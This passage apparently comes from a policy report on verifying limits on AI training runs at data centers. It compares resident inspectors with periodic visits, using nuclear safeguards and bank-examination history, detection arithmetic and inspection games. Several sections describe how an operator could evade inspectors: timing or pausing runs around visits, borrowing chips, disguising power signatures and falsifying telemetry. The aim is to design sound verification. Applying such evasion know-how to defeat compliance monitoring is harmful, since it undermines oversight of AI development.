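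The IAEA and Japan have run a joint laboratory at Rokkasho since 2005, according to Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority. But the plant was still unfinished in December 2023, so we can't yet judge from it how well continuous inspection works at a large commercial plant in full production. Tatsujiro Suzuki described the delays that month in an article excerpted by the University of Chicago.

Rokkasho shows the value of having inspectors on site during construction. Inspectors at a data center could record chips and cables as workers installed them, which would give them a trusted layout to check later changes against. Because operators keep adding hardware, a resident team would have repeated chances to do this.

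### Why centrifuge plants got visits

A centrifuge plant makes reactor fuel by passing uranium gas through long chains of spinning machines, called cascades. The same machines could make uranium for weapons if the operator rearranged the pipes or sent the gas through several times. The best way for inspectors to check for this is to enter the cascade hall. But centrifuge designs are commercial secrets, and leaked designs could help another country build a bomb.

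In *The Hexapartite Safeguards Project*, Walker (2017) found from government archives that disagreements, especially over access to sensitive areas, held up a standard inspection method for centrifuge enrichment plants for more than a decade. Six countries with centrifuge technology began working on a method in November 1980 with the IAEA and Euratom, the European nuclear inspectorate. Even Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands, which ran a joint enrichment program, struggled to agree. By late 1981, Britain and West Germany feared that the Dutch would make their own arrangement for the plant at Almelo.

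In an American contribution to the project, *Selection of Potential IAEA Inspection Strategies Involving Cascade Access*, Gordon, Stewart and colleagues (1981) considered 290 combinations of instruments, locations and procedures for a plant planned at Portsmouth, Ohio. They found 84 of them feasible and condensed these into ten strategies.

If inspectors carried radiation detectors through the hall, they would need to enter between once a week and once a month. With fixed detectors inside, they might need to enter only once a quarter or once a year. Other strategies put detectors on the roof or had the plant's employees carry sealed instruments. None of the ten strategies stationed inspectors in the hall. Gordon and colleagues judged that the cascade floor would give inspectors the most useful information but would also pose the greatest risk of revealing technology.

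After two and a half years, the project settled on "limited-frequency unannounced access", which is described in *Safeguards Approach for Gas Centrifuge Type Enrichment Plants* (Menzel, 1984). Inspectors could enter the cascade hall a few times a year at short notice. They compared the pipes with drawings and photographs, and could measure radiation, take samples and seal valves. They did the rest of their work outside the hall.

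The main alternative in the IAEA's 1985 guide was to keep inspectors out of the hall and surround it with monitoring equipment, which the IAEA thought would be complex, costly and intrusive. These documents compare short visits with monitoring from outside. They do not show that anyone seriously considered a permanent post in the hall, so the choice of short visits was not a decision against resident inspectors.

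The reasons behind it are relevant to resident posts, though. The more time an inspector spends among secret machines, the more they can learn about them. Visits were also enough because cheating would take time. The IAEA scheduled between 4 and 12 visits a year, depending on the plant, based on how long an operator would need to rearrange a cascade and then produce enough highly enriched uranium for a bomb.

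At the reference data center, the same rule would require a visit about every three hours, which in practice means having resident inspectors. Like the centrifuge plants of the 1980s, where secrecy limited inspectors' time in the cascade hall, a data center has secrets to protect, but a violation there takes much less time than any at those plants.

Centrifuge plants have since grown. In *Timely Verification at Large-Scale Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants*, Walker and Goldston (2017) simulated misuse of modern plants and found that inspectors there would also have difficulty detecting it in time. They propose instruments that could work unattended between visits.

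### Examiners at the banks

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises American national banks, began stationing examiners inside the largest ones in the 1990s. One of these banks, JPMorgan Chase, lost about $6 billion in 2012 on derivatives traded through its London office. The public learned of the trades from press reports that April, not from the examiners.

That June, the head of the OCC told the House Financial Services Committee (2012) that resident examiners do not review each of the millions of transactions a large bank makes every day. They mainly check whether the bank has sound ways of controlling its risks. Inspectors at a busy data center would likewise have to test the system that records computing jobs and examine only a sample. A host that could falsify the records might then hide a prohibited run from on-site inspectors.

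The examiners may also have lacked the right skills. According to an opinion article, American Banker's *OCC Lacks Resources to Spot Problems Like JPMorgan's*, only a few OCC examiners knew enough about derivatives to understand such trades. Five examiners covered the London office. Two official audits later examined the main supervisors. Treasury OIG's *OCC Needs to Strengthen Supervision of Trading Activities* (2014) covered the OCC, and Federal Reserve OIG's *The Board Should Enhance Its Supervisory Processes* (2014) covered the Federal Reserve. As their titles indicate, both called for improvements.

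The most direct criticism of using resident examiners came from a review that the OCC (2013) commissioned and published. Five current and former officials from Australia, Canada, Singapore and the International Monetary Fund reviewed the supervision of large and midsize banks in general. They found that resident examiners had good access to managers and information systems. The banks appreciated the close and frequent contact, which could mean that the examiners were well informed or that they were easy to get along with.

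But examiners inside one bank talked less to colleagues at other banks. Some stayed at the same bank for years, and the reviewers warned that they could "get stale" and become too familiar with its middle managers. This led to perceptions of regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the interests of the companies it oversees. Even without capture, the reviewers said, examiners who know only one bank may assume that its controls are adequate because they have nothing to compare them with.

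They recommended moving most residents into shared OCC offices and rotating all examiners among banks. Supervisors in their own countries kept more of their specialists in central teams that compared institutions. At one agency, specialists in large banks spent more than 30 percent of their review time on such comparisons.

The reviewers' professional advice is useful, but it is weak evidence of capture. They spent nine days on site, relied mainly on interviews and documents, and acknowledged that they could not analyze any area in depth. The OCC picked countries whose large banks had come through the 2008 financial crisis well. Those banks may have done better because of how supervisors worked, but their markets, rules and business also differed from those of US banks.

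The OCC accepted part of the peer reviewers' advice and promised, in its *Summary of Responses to Peer Review Recommendations* (2014), to move large-bank examiners to another bank every five years in cities with several large banks. About 130 of the 580 large-bank examiners already worked in shared offices, according to American Banker's *OCC Plans to Rotate Resident Examiners at Large Banks*. The plan would reduce the number of examiners on site but not the number assigned to each bank.

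Jonathan Fiechter, who led the review, acknowledged in American Banker's *Examiners in Residence Should Be Pulled Out of Megabanks* that examiners would have to fly in regularly where a large bank had few others nearby. Inspectors would face the same difficulty at remote data centers.

### Familiarity at a data center

Inspectors who work on site learn what is normal there and can ask about a change while it is happening. The Karlsruhe inspectors had this advantage, and a resident at a data center could find out within minutes why a hall suddenly drew more power. A visitor who saw the same jump in a log a month later would have to rely on records and memories. But the inspector at Davis-Besse also knew the plant, and people who see the same acid deposits or power spikes every week may stop thinking of them as warnings.

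Foreign inspectors would probably be harder to capture than bank examiners, because they would have a different employer and government and would be escorted. Because of that distance, they would also get less informal information. A technician who might mention a problem to an NRC resident over coffee would be less likely to tell a rival state's inspector. Milder capture could still occur if a team avoided awkward questions to keep its housing, outings and working relations pleasant. An inspector who hoped for a well-paid job in the AI industry would have another reason to be accommodating.

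Rotating inspectors reduces these risks, but they take their knowledge of the site with them when they leave. Ehinger and Johnson describe the IAEA's constantly changing staff as an obstacle to long projects, and the bank reviewers advised staggering moves so that some people who knew the institution always remained. At a data center, a few residents could stay for a year or two while specialists in chips and networks moved among sites. The specialists could then draw comparisons between sites that a single-site team could not.

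How much resident inspectors would improve detection at data centers remains uncertain. Agencies put residents at dangerous plants and complicated banks, where failures are more likely to occur and to attract investigators. Counting failures would therefore make residents look less effective than they are, and the problems they prevented would go uncounted. Governments could get better evidence from a trial at a few data centers. Operators would secretly start runs that broke a mock limit, and the organizers would compare how many the residents noticed with how many visiting teams found later.

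## The arithmetic of detection: resident presence against periodic visits

No trial has compared resident and visiting teams, so the comparison here is a calculation. The mathematics is simple, but the results depend on a few inputs, most of them assumptions. The training limit and chip speed come from the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues. The rest are round numbers for illustration: an average of 90 days between visits, a trace that lasts 180 days, instruments that give a false alarm in 0.1 percent of readings, and several guesses at how often inspectors would recognize a violation.

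### How fast a site can break the limit

Sixteen H100 chips would need 7.3 days, or about 631,000 seconds, to perform 10<sup>22</sup> operations, according to Scher and colleagues. That is the speed assumed for each chip at the reference site:

10<sup>22</sup> ÷ (16 × 631,000) ≈ 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second.

A site with N such chips performs N × 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. To reach the limit of 10<sup>24</sup>, it needs

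10<sup>24</sup> ÷ (N × 10<sup>15</sup>) = 10<sup>9</sup> ÷ N seconds.

A prohibited run therefore takes a billion chip-seconds, or about 278,000 chip-hours. That is 11.6 days on 1,000 chips, 28 hours on 10,000, and 2.8 hours on the reference site's 100,000 chips.

The division assumes perfect scaling, meaning that twice as many chips finish in half the time. Real chips lose time waiting for one another, and a run this small may not divide efficiently among 100,000 of them. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), which proposes checking training runs by sampling chips, deliberately makes the same assumption because it favors the cheater.

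### The chance that a visit falls within the run

Suppose that visits come at random and without warning, on average once every 90 days. On any given day the chance of a visit is about 1 in 90, however long ago the last one was. The chance that T days pass without a visit is then about (1 − 1/90)<sup>T</sup>. Dividing the time into ever shorter slices turns this into e<sup>−T/90</sup>, where e is about 2.718. The chance of at least one visit during the run is

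P = 1 − e<sup>−T/90</sup>.

For 1,000 chips, T is 11.6 days, e<sup>−0.129</sup> is 0.88, and P is 12 percent. The last column of the table gives the average gap between visits that would raise P to 90 percent.

| Chips in the run | Length of the run | Chance of a visit during it | Gap between visits needed for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 129 | 90 days | 63% | 39 days |
| 1,000 | 11.6 days | 12% | 5 days |
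| 10,000 | 28 hours | 1.3% | 12 hours |
| 100,000 | 2.8 hours | 0.13% | 1.2 hours |

Even these figures overstate how well periodic visits detect runs, because they assume that inspectors recognize any run in progress when they arrive and that the operator can't predict their visits. If inspectors come every 90 days on dates the operator knows, the operator can start a run as soon as they leave, and any run shorter than the gap will finish before they return. The 12 percent figure for 1,000 chips then falls to zero. Even a few hours' notice makes detection less likely. Training software routinely saves its progress, so the operator can stop the run before the inspectors arrive and resume from the last saved point after they leave.

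Long runs are the exception, because a fixed 90-day schedule always catches a run that lasts 90 days or more. Random visits sometimes leave gaps of half a year, so they miss a 90-day run 37 percent of the time.

### Evidence that outlasts the run

Visitors do much better if the run leaves a trace. Suppose that a trace survives for D days after the run ends, and that each visit during the run or those D days recognizes the violation with probability d. The window is now T + D days long. Visits that would recognize the violation come on average once every 90 ÷ d days, so

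P = 1 − e<sup>−d(T + D)/90</sup>.

When a run at the reference site leaves a trace that lasts 180 days, inspectors have an 86 percent chance of discovering the run if they recognize the trace on every visit (d = 1) and a 63 percent chance if they recognize it on half of their visits (d = 0.5). The length of the run no longer matters much, since the chances for the 11.6-day run on 1,000 chips are 88 and 66 percent.

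So periodic visits can work if reliable traces survive. Their success then depends on D and d, both of which the host can influence. The formula also treats each visit as an independent chance of detection, which is optimistic because an operator who has disguised a trace well enough to fool one inspector may well fool the next. If half of all traces are impossible to recognize however often inspectors look, the 63 percent drops to 43 percent.

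Lasting traces also weaken the argument for surprise visits. If visits are 90 days apart, a 180-day trace is always present for two of them. If the operator cannot erase it, known dates give a detection probability of 100 percent for d = 1 and 75 percent for d = 0.5, both better than random dates. *Relational enforcement* (Wagner and Knoepfle, 2021) presents a formal model with a related result, in which regular, predictable inspections produce the most compliance. Breaches in the model persist over time, and the inspected party can report them voluntarily. The model therefore fits a site where the trace cannot be erased better than one where a violation lasts only a few hours. Surprise still matters if the operator can erase the trace once it knows the date of a visit.

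Discovery may also come too late. *Timely inspection and deterrence* defines the "critical time" as the longest inspectors can take to detect a violation if the agreement is to meet its objectives. According to *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger 2020), the IAEA has set critical times for nuclear material that range from seven days for plutonium metal to a year for low-enriched uranium. These times reflect how long a state would need to turn each material into weapon parts.

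The critical time for an AI model depends on the purpose of detection. To prevent the model from being created, inspectors must detect the run before it ends, so a trace left afterward is useless. Detection within months may be soon enough to expose the violator. With random visits and a 180-day trace that every inspector recognizes, discovery comes on average about two months after the run, by which time the operator could have copied the model many times.

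### Making chips keep a trace

Shavit proposes creating the trace deliberately. Software built into each chip would interrupt it at random moments and store a hash of the model weights in the chip's memory, and the operator would keep records of every training run. Inspectors would later pick chips at random, read the hashes and ask the operator to show which run had produced those weights. The operator could do this without handing over the data, and refusing would count against it.

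How many chips must they check? In Shavit's examples, each chip saves a snapshot once every ten days on average, and inspectors want a 90 percent chance of catching a run within 30 days. Applied to the reference site and a limit of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, the calculation goes like this:

1. The limit equals about 11,600 chip-days, so an operator who spreads that much computing over 30 days needs about 386 chips.
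2. After 30 days, 95 percent of those chips hold at least one snapshot. That makes 367 incriminating chips, or 0.37 percent of the site.
3. The chance that s random checks all miss them is (1 − 0.0037)<sup>s</sup>. It falls to 10 percent when s is about 630.

That is about 7,600 checks a year. Shavit expects one inspector to manage at least 1,000, so eight people could do the job.

Running faster does not help the cheater, because the number of snapshots depends on chip-days, which are the same whether 386 chips work for a month or the whole site works for 2.8 hours. In the fast case, about 1,160 snapshots are spread over almost as many chips, so 200 checks are enough. Snapshots therefore make the short run, which ordinary visits miss, easier to catch than the month-long one.

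A snapshot from before the model passed the limit doesn't prove a violation, because the operator could have stopped there. Shavit therefore guarantees detection only for runs of at least twice the limit, and the figures above apply to the second half of such a run. Inspectors can extend the guarantee to runs at the limit itself by halving the threshold in the formula, which roughly doubles the number of checks.

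The design also needs security features that many existing chips lack. A state with unlimited access to its own chips could probably defeat the software, so inspectors would have to examine each sampled chip for physical tampering as well.

In Shavit's worldwide example of ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, catching a run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP would take roughly 232,000 checks a year and 232 inspectors. The IAEA had 280 active inspectors in 2021. The number of checks rises as the limit falls, so the draft agreement's limit, which is a tenth as high, would require more than 2,000 inspectors.

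Another possible trace is the operator's record of computing time. Scher and Thiergart describe "compute accounting", in which the operator lists what its chips did, inspectors verify the entries, and the operator shows that too few chip-hours remain for a violation. A prohibited run would use 278,000 of the reference site's 216 million chip-hours in 90 days, or 0.13 percent. Over a year the share is 0.03 percent, compared with 0.4 percent for a significant quantity of plutonium at the IAEA's example reprocessing plant. Many data centers presumably leave more than 0.13 percent of their chip-hours idle, so inspectors would need proof that chips reported as idle were in fact idle.

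### What constant presence is worth

For resident inspectors, the formula is simpler:

P = c × q,

where c is the share of time they cover and q is the chance that they and their instruments recognize a run while it is happening. A team on duty around the clock has c = 1, and its detection probability is just q. Gaps in coverage cost more than the formula suggests if the operator can see them. Inspectors who work eight hours a day cover a third of the time on average and none of the night, when the operator would start the run.

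With q at 90 percent, residents beat every visiting scheme above except fixed dates with an indelible trace that inspectors never miss. With q at 10 percent, they detect one run in ten, and lose badly to visitors who come four times a year and recognize half of the traces they meet. At the reference site, the break-even points are:

- 0.13 percent if runs leave no trace;
- 63 percent if traces last 180 days and random visits recognize half of them;
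- 86 percent if random visits recognize all of them.

The value of a resident post therefore depends at least as much on its instruments as on its people. Only measurements on working hardware can supply q, but Scher and Thiergart think it would probably be difficult to classify what chips do from outside measures such as power consumption if a state were trying to hide something. They suggest it might be feasible if inspectors had temporary access to the code and could learn what each kind of job looks like on that site.

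Residents with a right of entry can also look for traces, which a team confined to the gate cannot do. If q is 30 percent and their search for traces succeeds 63 percent of the time, the chance that both methods fail is 0.7 × 0.37, which leaves a detection probability of 74 percent. Residents would also find a trace sooner than a visitor would.

Residents are also more likely to detect a violation if the state repeats it. A state that wanted to keep up with AI progress in secret would probably need many prohibited runs. Even with q at 10 percent, residents have a 65 percent chance of noticing at least one run in ten, while for trace-free random visits at the reference site the chance is still only about 1 percent. These figures assume that misses are independent, but a disguise that works once may keep working.

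Operators can also make a run harder for the residents' instruments to detect by using less of the site and taking longer. A run on a tenth of the site adds only a tenth as much power or traffic but takes ten times as long. Averaging ten times as many readings recovers a factor of about three (the square root of ten), provided the errors in the readings are independent, so the signal is about a third as clear. The longer run also gives visitors more time to arrive, so a mixture of residents and visits would leave the operator fewer good choices than either alone.

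### Nine false alarms a year

An instrument that takes a reading every hour takes 8,760 a year. If 0.1 percent of readings from permitted work look like prohibited training, the team gets about nine false alarms a year at one site and about 220 across 25 sites. With a reading every minute, it would get more than 500 false alarms a year at each site, unless it combined readings before raising an alarm.

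If an operator cheats once in ten years and the instruments detect cheating 90 percent of the time, the team can expect about 88 false alarms and 0.9 real ones over those ten years, so roughly 99 of every 100 alarms would be false.

Raising the alarm threshold reduces false alarms, but inspectors then miss more violations. The table shows this trade-off for hourly readings with random errors that follow a bell curve. It assumes that a training run would produce either a weak signal, 1.5 standard deviations above normal, or a strong one, five above. Avenhaus and Krieger use the 1.5 figure for illustration in their 2020 book. The last two columns give the chance of catching the run in a single reading.

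| False alarms per reading | False alarms a year | Weak signal caught | Strong signal caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 438 | 44% | over 99% |
| 1% | 88 | 20% | over 99% |
| 0.1% | 9 | 6% | 97% |
| 0.001% | 1 in 11 years | 0.3% | 77% |

A team can catch most runs with few false alarms if the signal is strong, but no threshold achieves both if it is weak. A claimed value of q therefore means little without the corresponding false alarm rate.

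A second, independent instrument helps if the signal is strong. Requiring both instruments to exceed the 0.1 percent threshold in the same hour cuts false alarms to about one a century and still catches 94 percent of strong signals. This works only if the instruments fail for different reasons; a second power meter doesn't help if the same innocent job looks like training on both.

Periodic visits produce fewer false alarms because there are fewer occasions for error. Avenhaus and Krieger (2011), in *Unannounced Interim Inspections*, analyzed two surprise visits a year to a nuclear plant. They concluded that planners could ignore false alarms when choosing the dates, although false alarms could cause technical and organizational trouble. That conclusion does not carry over to monitoring that takes thousands of instrument readings.

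### Counting chips

Missing chips call for different arithmetic, because a chip that has gone stays gone until someone brings it back. Suppose that a share f of the declared chips is missing, and inspectors ask to see n chips picked at random from the list of serial numbers. The chance of finding at least one gap is

P = 1 − (1 − f)<sup>n</sup>.

If 1 percent of the chips are missing, 300 checks have a 95 percent chance of detecting the loss. The size of the site barely affects this, so 300 checks work about as well for a million chips as for 100,000. If only 0.1 percent are missing, the same 300 checks detect the loss just 26 percent of the time, and it takes about 3,000 checks to reach 95 percent.

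At the reference site, 1 percent is 1,000 chips, which could complete a prohibited run elsewhere in 11.6 days. The operator could remove them after one visit and return them before the next, so inspectors would find every serial number in place. The draft agreement requires an updated register of chips at least every 90 days, but the borrowed chips would appear correctly in both the old and the updated register. As few as 129 chips could finish a run in 90 days, not counting the time to move them.

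Only continuous observation, by a team at the gate or by cameras that nobody has tampered with, can detect chips that are removed and returned between visits. Someone who carried out 1,000 chips in bags, ten at a time, would have to pass the gate 100 times. If guards searched only one bag in 20, at random, they would still have a more than 99 percent chance of catching at least one load. But 1,000 chips also fit in 14 of Nvidia's 72-chip racks, which a truck or two could move in a night, so guards would have to open every truck rather than a sample.

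Visiting inspectors with a good list are therefore nearly as effective as residents at detecting permanent losses, and they need far less time on site, but they are nearly useless for detecting borrowed chips.

### Inspection as a game

The formulas so far treat the operator's timing as fixed or random, but a real operator watches the inspectors and chooses when to act. Inspection games, the mathematical models of this contest, began with arms control. In the RAND Corporation memorandum *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, Dresher (1962) asked how an inspector with a fixed number of inspections should spread them over a longer series of opportunities, such as items from an assembly line or seismic events under a nuclear test ban. *Inspection games in arms control* dates a later phase of the work from 1985, when agreements such as the INF Treaty raised new problems for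 theorists.

The smallest case has two periods and one visit. Suppose a successful violation is worth +1 to the operator, getting caught −1, and obeying 0. If the operator cannot tell whether an inspection has taken place, the inspector does best to pick one of the two periods at random, with equal probability. Any violation then has a 50% chance of being caught, and the operator gains nothing on average.

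Now let the operator see the visit. If the inspector comes in the first period, the second is free for cheating. Let x be the probability of a visit in the first period. Violating at once is worth (1 − x) − x = 1 − 2x on average. Waiting is worth x, because the operator then violates only if the visit has already happened. The inspector can do no better than make the two equal:

1 − 2x = x, so x = 1/3.

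The operator's expected gain rises from 0 to 1/3. In their 2020 book, Avenhaus and Krieger show that an operator who can see the visit gains an advantage for any positive penalty. The operator can always see inspectors arrive, but an instrument can check without the operator knowing. This favors installing instruments whose readings the host cannot predict, whoever looks after them.

von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, gives a general solution that also covers repeated violations. With one visit to spread over three periods, and gains and penalties as above, the inspector should come in the first period with probability 1/4, in the second with 1/4 and in the third with 1/2. Holding back makes sense because a visit deters only while it might still come. With four visits in 12 months, the chance of a visit in the first month should be 29 percent, a little less than the 33 percent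 of an even spread, and a single violation is worth 0.42 to the operator.

However, good timing cannot make up for too few visits. If the year is divided into 360 days, the run takes one day, and there are still four visits, the same formula gives the operator an expected gain of 0.98, almost as much as with no inspectors.

Inspectors can do better by publicly committing to a random schedule, announcing the odds of a visit but not the dates. Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (1995) call this leadership in their survey *Inspection Games*. When both sides choose at the same time, the operator must sometimes cheat to stay unpredictable. Von Stengel finds that once the inspector has committed to the odds, the operator complies for as long as visits remain.

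Any fixed yearly quota of inspections, such as the limit of 20 challenge inspections per country in the draft agreement, has a weakness late in the year: once the last inspection has been used, none remains to deter a violation. Resident inspectors avoid this problem. Visits drawn at random with no fixed total also avoid it, but they make the budget unpredictable.

This result depends on the penalty being large enough, and the condition is easy to state for a single run. Let G be what the operator gains from an undetected run and L what detection costs. Cheating does not pay if P × L is greater than (1 − P) × G, or

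L ÷ G > (1 − P) ÷ P.

At the reference site, random visits without traces would deter only an operator who feared detection about 780 times as much as it valued the model. With resident inspectors and q at 10 percent, the required ratio falls to 9. For visits with traces that last 180 days and a 50 percent chance of recognition each time, it is about 0.6. Neither G nor L can be derived mathematically. Avenhaus and Krieger call such quantities political parameters, and warn that some of their models can be used for concrete advice but others are idealized and have no known application. A government might cheat despite a 90 percent chance of detection if it expected a prohibited model to give it a decisive military advantage and thought the worst response would be sanctions.

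## What measurements can reveal about the computing inside

A resident team's chance of detecting a prohibited run depends mostly on whether it can use its instruments to recognize one in progress. Several research groups tested parts of this problem in 2026, mostly on a single chip. The signals they used are clearer when measured closer to the chips, but those measurements are also more intrusive.

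### From the gate and the fence

Inspectors at the gate can count chips but can't see what they compute. Full racks are hard to miss because they weigh more than a ton, but single chips are harder to track because the operator regularly sends out failed ones and brings in replacements. If 5 percent of the reference site's 39,500 chips failed each year, about 38 would leave every week, and inspectors would have to match each one to their list.

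A meter on the incoming power lines gives a rough upper limit on the computing inside. By Epoch AI's estimates, Colossus 2 needs about 845 watts of IT power for each H100-equivalent and Horinger about 2,100, so the same reading could mean two and a half times as much computing at Colossus 2 as at Horinger. Operators also choose how hard to run their chips. Ardestani, Piga and colleagues (2026), in *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster*, describe a 150-megawatt Meta data center with 83,000 Nvidia GB200 chips. They calculated that the site would do the most work with each chip limited to 80 percent of its maximum power, because the power saved could run more chips.

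The meter must also cover every source of power, because on a grid meter, a data center that has switched to its own generators can look just like one that has cut back its computing. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (Cheerla and Yogarathnam, 2026) reports that about 3,800 megawatts of load moved to backup supplies in July 2026 after a single fault on PJM's grid in the eastern United States.

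Inspectors could check the power meter against the heat a site produces, because nearly all the electricity ends up as heat in the cooling system. At a water-cooled site, they could measure the water's flow and rise in temperature. Removing 87 megawatts of heat with water that warms by 10 degrees Celsius takes about two cubic meters of water a second. A large mismatch with the power meter would suggest a hidden supply or a faulty instrument. Because pipes and water warm slowly, these measurements can show a site's power use over several minutes but not its second-to-second changes.

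The capacity of a site's external network link shows whether the site could share a training run with other sites. It reveals little about a run that stays within the site, because the chips exchange their data over the internal network. Each of the 83,000 chips in the Meta cluster has an internal connection of 800 gigabits a second. Together, these connections have about 660,000 times the capacity of one 100-gigabit link, which *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* treats as typical for a data center's external connection.

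### Power swings in training

A large training run makes a data center's power draw rise and fall in a regular pattern that a fast meter might detect from the fence. In ordinary synchronous training, no chip can start the next step until the slowest one has finished and they have all exchanged their corrections to the weights. Thousands of chips therefore work and pause together, typically once every one to ten seconds. *EasyRider* (2026), which presents equipment for smoothing these swings, reports that an H100's power drops by 80 percent almost instantly when it pauses to communicate. Inference doesn't produce this shared pattern because users' requests arrive at different times and take different amounts of work.

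*A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) estimates that when an H100's power draw falls from 700 watts to 100, the load on the grid drops by 667 watts, after allowing for losses in the power supply. If 100,000 H100s did this at the same time, the load would drop by 66.7 megawatts. Real swings may be much smaller, because good training software lets chips compute and communicate at the same time. Large jobs also change the load abruptly when they start, save their progress or recover from a fault. *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026) puts these changes at tens to hundreds of megawatts a second.

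Grid companies have already measured such rhythms. In a year of data, the Virginia utility Dominion found a load that rose and fell about every 2.5 seconds. Cheerla and Yogarathnam recount that this pattern came from the data centers' computing, though engineers first mistook it for a stability problem. But computing does not cause every rhythm. The owner of one facility confirmed that its backup power units had caused a faster oscillation.

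Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated how well inspectors could detect training from power readings. Their software splits five minutes of readings into overlapping 16-second frames and measures how strongly the power varies at each frequency. It then searches for a peak near one cycle a second that persists from frame to frame, even if it drifts. When the operator did not try to hide the training, the software detected it in at least 96 percent of five-minute windows, with false alarms in 1 percent of windows without a large training run. The meter had to take at least two readings a second. A billing meter that records every 15 minutes would be too slow, but many grid instruments take 30 or 60 readings a second.

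A year has about 105,000 five-minute windows, so a 1 percent false-alarm rate would flag a compliant site about a thousand times a year. To reduce false alarms, Kimpson and colleagues also tested a method that accumulates evidence over a day and raises a false alarm on about one day in a thousand. When operators tried to evade detection, this method caught at least 87 percent of runs within 24 hours.

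Prohibited runs at the reference site would be much shorter than that. The most effective disguise in the study required 93 percent more computing to produce an equally good model, which would lengthen a 2.8-hour run to about 5.4 hours. After six hours, the simulated test had caught only 75 percent of the runs that used this disguise.

The simulation also treats small training runs, each using 1.25 percent of the site's AI power, as part of the permitted background. At the reference site, one such run would use about 1,250 H100-equivalents, enough to break the limit in a little over nine days. The study therefore does not show that a meter at the fence could detect the slower, smaller violations. Its results also depend on a model of inference power that Kimpson and colleagues built and have not checked against real measurements.

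The signal may also fade for innocent reasons. Large swings in power use can endanger the grid, and the utility Southern Company limits them to 10 megawatts at the frequencies where training is most visible. *EasyRider* describes batteries that spread a sudden change in power use over 30 seconds or more. If operators install such equipment, inspectors will need meters between the batteries and the chips, which may mean going inside the data center.

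### Counts, seals and cameras

Inspectors with access to the halls could walk past all 550 racks of the reference site in an hour or two. But a rack with missing chips can look full from outside, so they would have to open some racks and read the serial numbers. To avoid repeating the count the next day, they would need to know which racks nobody had touched since.

The IAEA uses seals and cameras for this purpose at nuclear facilities. To apply its traditional metal seal, an inspector threads a wire through a latch and snaps two small caps together around the wire's ends. Nobody can reopen the caps without damaging them. The IAEA records random marks inside each seal before using it, so its laboratory can later distinguish the original from a copy.

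Another type of seal uses a bundle of optical fibers. When the inspector closes the seal, a blade cuts some of the fibers at random, and light shining through the others makes a pattern that inspectors can photograph and compare on the spot. Electronic seals send light through a fiber loop and record the time of every opening.

A seal shows afterward that someone opened the cabinet, but it does not keep anyone out or show what was inside when the inspector closed the door.

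IAEA cameras have tamper-evident housings and backup batteries. They take pictures at intervals shorter than the time someone would need to remove the material in view. The cameras digitally sign each image so that inspectors can detect altered or replaced images. Inspectors then review the images for movements that do not match the operator's declarations.

Seals and cameras don't show what a running chip is doing. Seals would work well on stored or disconnected chips, but in a busy hall, technicians would break them whenever they replaced a failed part. Resident inspectors could check the rack and reseal it the same day, whereas with quarterly visits, unsealed racks would accumulate between inspections. Cameras would suit busy aisles better, and a fixed field of view could keep screens and documents out of the picture.

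### Power and cables in the halls

Meters inside the buildings can show where the power goes. The Meta data center has five buildings, each with four halls, and each hall has three main switchboards rated at about 3 megawatts. Inspectors would need 60 meters to cover all the switchboards, one for about every 1,400 chips. If power use in several halls rose and fell together, those halls would probably be working on one large job. A meter at the fence would show the same pattern but not how many halls were involved.

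Inspectors would get more accurate readings from their own meters than from those in the racks. Ardestani and colleagues found that the racks' power supplies consistently overestimated consumption. Meta's engineers correct the figures using sensors at the panels that feed groups of racks.

The speed of the cables between chips shows what the chips can do together. If a model has 100 billion weights and the correction to each takes two bytes, the chips must combine 200-gigabyte sets of corrections at every training step. A group of 128 chips, each with a connection of 800 gigabits a second, could send that amount in about 16 milliseconds. Over a shared link of one gigabit a second, it would take about 27 minutes. A thousand-word answer to a user is only a few kilobytes, so even the slower link could send it almost at once.

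Large models run on many connected chips during both training and inference, so fast cables do not prove that training is taking place. Inspectors could learn more by measuring the traffic. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* suggests that taps on the internal network could capture the numbers that the chips use in their calculations. These numbers would reveal far more than a power reading, both to inspectors and to anyone who stole the data. Baker and colleagues list analyzing such traffic as an unsolved research problem.

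### Experiments on working chips

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes software that could tell training from other work without access to the model or its data. It used readings that Nvidia chips already provide once a second, such as power, temperature and memory use. Rahman and Tajdari recorded 1,404 runs of training, inference and other work on nine types of chip, with up to eight chips at a time. However, the operator controls the software that reports the readings and could falsify them, so the method needs secure hardware that does not yet exist.

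In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around an H200 chip's power cable to avoid relying on the operator's software. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 AI models and 25 other tasks. Training stood out mainly when the chip updated the model's weights, a step that uses less power than the rest of training. Gargiulo and Kulp expect such probes to require physical access and probably continuous on-site monitoring, which a resident team could provide.

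A third experiment tested whether a chip was doing only what its operator had declared. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded the supply current of an H200 while it did permitted work. Software learned the normal pattern and raised an alarm at anything else. The test used one small model and 23.4 hours of recordings.

The table compares these experiments with the simulation of a whole data center. The misleading operators in the last column tried to make training look like something else.

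| Study | Signal | Cooperative operator | False alarms | Misleading operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Chips' own sensors, nine types of chip | 98.2% of readings classified correctly | 3.06% of readings from other work | 43–87% detected in the hardest cases |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Probe on one H200 | 97% of recordings classified correctly | Part of the 3% classified wrongly | 48–88% detected in the hardest case, at least 98% with an extra test |
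| Kimpson | Probe on one H200 | At least 99.9% of training windows flagged | One in 8.8 hours | All 188 hidden episodes detected |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated site meter | At least 96% of windows detected | 1% of windows | At least 87% of runs detected within a day |

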